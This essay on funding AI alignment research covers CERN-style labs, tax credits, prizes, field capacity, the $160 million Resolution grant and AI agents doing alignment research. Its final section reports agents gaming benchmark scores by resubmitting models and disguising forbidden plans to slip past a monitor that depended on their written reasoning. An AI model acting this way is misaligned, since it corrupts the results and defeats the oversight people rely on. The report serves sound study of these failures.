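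People also use "CERN for AI" to mean different things, including an institute that tests models and a joint project to build them. The online post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a new laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the companies unless they paused, and that a research centre without enforcement powers would not change their incentives. The first point is persuasive. The second is a good reason to want enforcement as well as research, but inspectors would still need researchers to tell them what to look for.

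Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, supports an international body for AI research but says the idea has a low "policy readiness level". In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that answers doubts about feasibility and gives companies and countries a reason to join. CERN's founders had an easier job because particle physicists had few trade secrets to protect. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, also favours an international body but stresses that unusual historical conditions made CERN possible. The European Commission has started smaller schemes, but a critic in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* considers them far short of what Europe needs.

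### Tax credits, prizes and promises to buy

A fund could avoid choosing researchers by giving companies a tax credit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) would let a company take 25 per cent of its qualifying research spending off its tax bill if it spent more than in the previous year, published its findings and maintained a public policy on managing risk. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group planned to press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package. It appears to have remained a proposal.

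If the credit covers only the increase over the previous year's spending, it would favour stop-start research, which makes it hard to keep a team together. A company that raises its spending from $100 million to $140 million and keeps it there for ten years would get $10 million in the first year and nothing after that, or 2.5 per cent of the extra $400 million it spends. A company that switches between $100 million and $140 million every year would get $10 million each time it goes back up, or 25 per cent of its extra spending.

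If the credit instead covered all qualifying spending in any year of growth, the first company would get $35 million, mostly for work it was already doing. Measuring increases from a fixed year would solve the stop-start problem, but AI companies are growing so fast that they would probably have spent more anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation has published a formula with adjustable variables, so the group may be open to other designs.

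The big advantage of a tax credit is that it reaches the people with access to frontier models. But the proposed list of qualifying research also includes data privacy, bias and collaboration between people and AI. A company could claim the credit for improving its products, or relabel research it already does, without doing any more alignment work.

TaxProf Blog's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) describes a broader scheme, in which customers would also get a credit for buying safe AI, and penalties on companies that broke the rules would fund public research. To grant the credit, officials would need a list of safe products, which is hard to write when nobody can reliably measure safety.

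A government that offers a prize pays only if somebody succeeds. The researchers take the risk, so the prize has to be much larger than the cost of the work. A team that needs $10 million and has a 20 per cent chance of winning breaks even on average only if the prize is $50 million. The team also has to raise the $10 million first, which is easier for a company than for a university.

Advance purchase commitments, like the one proposed for secure data centres, could also work for software. A government might promise to buy 100 licences, at $500,000 each, for software that finds at least 95 per cent of planted backdoors and wrongly flags no more than 1 per cent of clean models. This would reward the developer for making the software usable, because the government wouldn't pay for a method that worked only in a paper.

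Alignment funders have made little use of either approach. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records a $75,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for a contest on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI system that will not resist being switched off. Entrants submitted ideas, so the judges assessed how promising those ideas were, much as grant reviewers do.

Paying for results works only if the funder can tell whether they have been achieved. Suppose 100 teams submit methods for making AI models honest, and two of the methods work. If the government's test passes those two and one in ten of the others, the government will pay for about 12 methods, ten of which don't work. Companies might then rely on those ten because they had won a government prize.

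Prizes could still work for problems where the organisers know the answer, as NIST did when it planted trojans, or where anyone can check it, as with a mathematical proof. For most of alignment, grants seem safer, because researchers who get paid either way can more easily admit that an idea failed, while a team that needs $50 million to recover its costs has a strong reason to look for weaknesses in the test.

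### Could the field use the money?

Estimates of alignment's absorptive capacity, the amount of money it can use well, have changed quickly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) that grant-makers had for years lacked good people and projects to fund, but had run short of money within a month or two. His evidence was mostly word of mouth.

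In the discussion under that post, Wentworth still opposed a huge increase in public funding. If a government put $100 billion into alignment, he argued, people with nominally relevant projects would flood in and soon be more than 90 per cent of the field. Ideas succeed in a field when they convince its typical researcher, so standards would fall to suit the newcomers, who would then review each other's grant applications. He compared this to psychology, where weak studies became famous because most psychologists did not know enough statistics to spot the flaws. Cancer research can survive a lot of bad work because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help, but alignment has no equivalent test.

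Other commenters pointed out that alignment was a tiny field with room to grow, and that machine learning had kept making progress even after it became very large and received a lot of public money. They also thought the danger was smaller in experimental work, where researchers can see whether a method has any effect. Wentworth replied that the problems most likely to kill people are the ones with poor feedback, so researchers would neglect them if they chose problems that gave good feedback.

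Wentworth is probably right that $100 billion given out quickly would badly damage standards. But Fox's fund would take almost 28 years to spend that much. Leaving aside any speed-up in AI development, Wentworth thought the benefit would be at least ten times smaller than if it grew in proportion to spending, and possibly negative. If it were exactly ten times smaller, $100 billion would still do as much good as $10 billion spent at the old standard. Governments could also limit the damage by using several funders with different reviewers, so that researchers could still get money if one panel had poor judgement.

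In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, published on Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky worries that governments are "stickier" than companies, because they find it harder to drop rules and projects that no longer make sense. He also worries that they care too much about beating other countries and too little about dangers that everyone shares. He still includes alignment research funded through NSF and DARPA, ideally aimed at the most important problems, among the few things he thinks governments should do now.

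The programmes so far have been easier to change than Karnofsky feared. ARIA dropped an £18 million competition after a few conversations, and AI Forge rewrote its agenda after one round. But both were small and new. A European laboratory with a €30 billion budget, thousands of staff and a site that several countries had competed to host would be much harder to close.

The number of rejected applications is some evidence that the field can use more money. At the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000, the 41 shortlisted teams that UK AISI turned down would have cost about £18 million. Funding all 800 applications, regardless of quality, would have cost £360 million, or about $480 million. The Global Alignment Fund could cover that amount seven times each year.

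So the applications support spending tens of millions more on grants of this kind, but they provide little evidence about whether to spend billions. AISI normally limited grants to £1 million, and researchers might have proposed much larger projects without that limit. Coefficient Giving, which has no such limit, still turns down good proposals. But it also reports having more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its main constraint is its own staff's time.

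Researchers can still prepare for a larger fund before one exists. After a serious incident, politicians might offer billions within weeks and would have to choose from whatever plans were ready. A proposal with a budget, a location and somebody to lead it would have a big advantage over a good idea that nobody had worked out. Without such proposals, much of the money could go to people who were quick to apply but had little interest in alignment. Writing one costs a few salaries at most, so it is worth doing even if the money probably won't come.

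### A $160 million grant

Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026, is the best example so far of a lot of money arriving quickly. In July it announced a grant of $160 million (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026), more than four times the Alignment Project's total. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the whole process took six weeks from the first conversation. AISI took more than six months from opening its fund to announcing the first awards.

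Coefficient Giving promised $108 million outright. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. This is a sensible way to fund a laboratory when it is unclear how much money it can put to use, and governments could copy it. An official could promise a laboratory enough money to plan for growth without having to pay for staff it never hired.

Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. If it averaged 60 people and the full grant lasted three years, it would spend almost $900,000 per person each year. That includes salaries well above what universities and other non-profits pay, as well as computing for AI agents and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for training large models.

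Resolution's research areas include debate, the theory of how models learn, and game theory. It describes these as bets that could all fail, though a partial success in one might fill a gap in another. Researchers in separate organisations might exchange ideas every six months, which is too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away. This is a reasonable argument for one large team, but such a team would give up some of the variety that AISI got from funding 60 separate ones.

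The grant also shows that money can move researchers faster than it can produce new ones. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads Resolution, and several of his colleagues come from AISI's alignment team. Others come from Timaeus, a smaller non-profit. They may achieve more together and with better computing, but because they were already working on alignment, the gain is smaller than the new organisation's total output. The departures from AISI might also help to explain why it no longer expects a second round of the Alignment Project in 2026, though AISI has not given a reason.

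Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its own hiring may worsen the shortage. It does not plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring. A government that wanted to help the field use more money could fund doctorates and early research posts for those people, but most would take several years to become experienced.

### Buying research from AI agents

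Resolution proposes to get around the shortage of people by giving much of the work to AI. This was barely possible in 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the individual neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. The Foundation for American Innovation reported that GPT-4 gave good explanations for about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a much more impressive result. Nine copies of Claude worked on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do with reliable supervision. Human researchers closed 23 per cent of that gap in seven days. Claude closed 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, according to *Anthropic's AI Researchers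 Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026).

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems, testing ten kinds of misbehaviour such as deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the fault out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

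Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test questions as training data. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. All five agents could see each other's results.

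Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the distance to a perfect score it covered:

$$\text{Gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A training method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40 to 70 per cent, for example, would have closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The researchers combined the benchmark results by multiplying them and taking a root, so a method that did nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

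Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. They also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost all cases, they reduced bad behaviour in conversations of one to five turns that another AI system had designed to provoke it. These additional results are much better evidence than a higher score on the original tests.

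Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven faults that people worked on, the best AI method beat the best human one. On deception, the AI methods closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the human methods.

The comparison favours the AI agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts, while the people never saw how their ideas performed. On deception, Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20 per cent, far less than its lead over the human average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct contest. More convincingly, the agents did equally well with or without a human idea to start from, which suggests that they did not need an expert to set their direction on problems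 of this kind.

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips for training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. A government could buy a great deal of research at these prices, but it might not get much variety because the agents tended to settle on one published approach. In the work on flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own honest answers.

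In the fuller account on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Chen and colleagues report that the training that improved safety also made the models worse at following instructions. Scores fell after training for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The samples were so small that the check would usually fail to detect a drop of less than about 11 points. A company might not accept a model that had become that much less useful.

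They then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the harder job of improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent of the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet was working directly to improve the model's score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, whereas Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many other problems. The result is promising, but it does not mean that 60 hours of work could replace that training.

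### What people still have to judge

A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. A few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from an attempt that the monitor had flagged, but the monitor was also Claude, and it relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. A more capable agent might not reveal them. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

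Even honest agents could produce research that misleads people. In an AISI paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much of alignment consists of tasks that have no clear marking criteria and on which human judgement is unreliable. One such task is deciding whether good behaviour in a test means that a more capable model will behave well in the world. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice.

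Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each would have missed a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is one in ten billion. But if copies of the same AI system did all ten, they may share a flaw. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that makes every study miss the danger, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5 per cent, and paying for another hundred studies by the same system would not bring it below that.

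Human researchers share blind spots too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the resulting mistakes, but in alignment people might discover them only after releasing a dangerous system.

Resolution takes this argument seriously, and two of its founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped write the paper. It responds by combining experiments with mathematics, because a proof is easier to check than a judgement about what an experiment means. AI agents have recently become much better at proving theorems. But people still have to choose definitions that capture what they care about, which Resolution thinks may be the hardest part of mathematics. It is not confident that automation will work in time.

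Computing can therefore replace some scarce researchers on faults that people already know how to measure, and may be a good use of public money. The money could also pay for tests that take days, which Chen and colleagues think some of the more serious faults will need. But agents produce results much faster than people can check them. If an expert spent one hour on each of the 150 methods for a single fault, at $150 an hour, the checking would cost $22,500, more than 20 times as much as running the agents. A fund that spent billions of dollars on agents would soon run short of experienced researchers to check the results.
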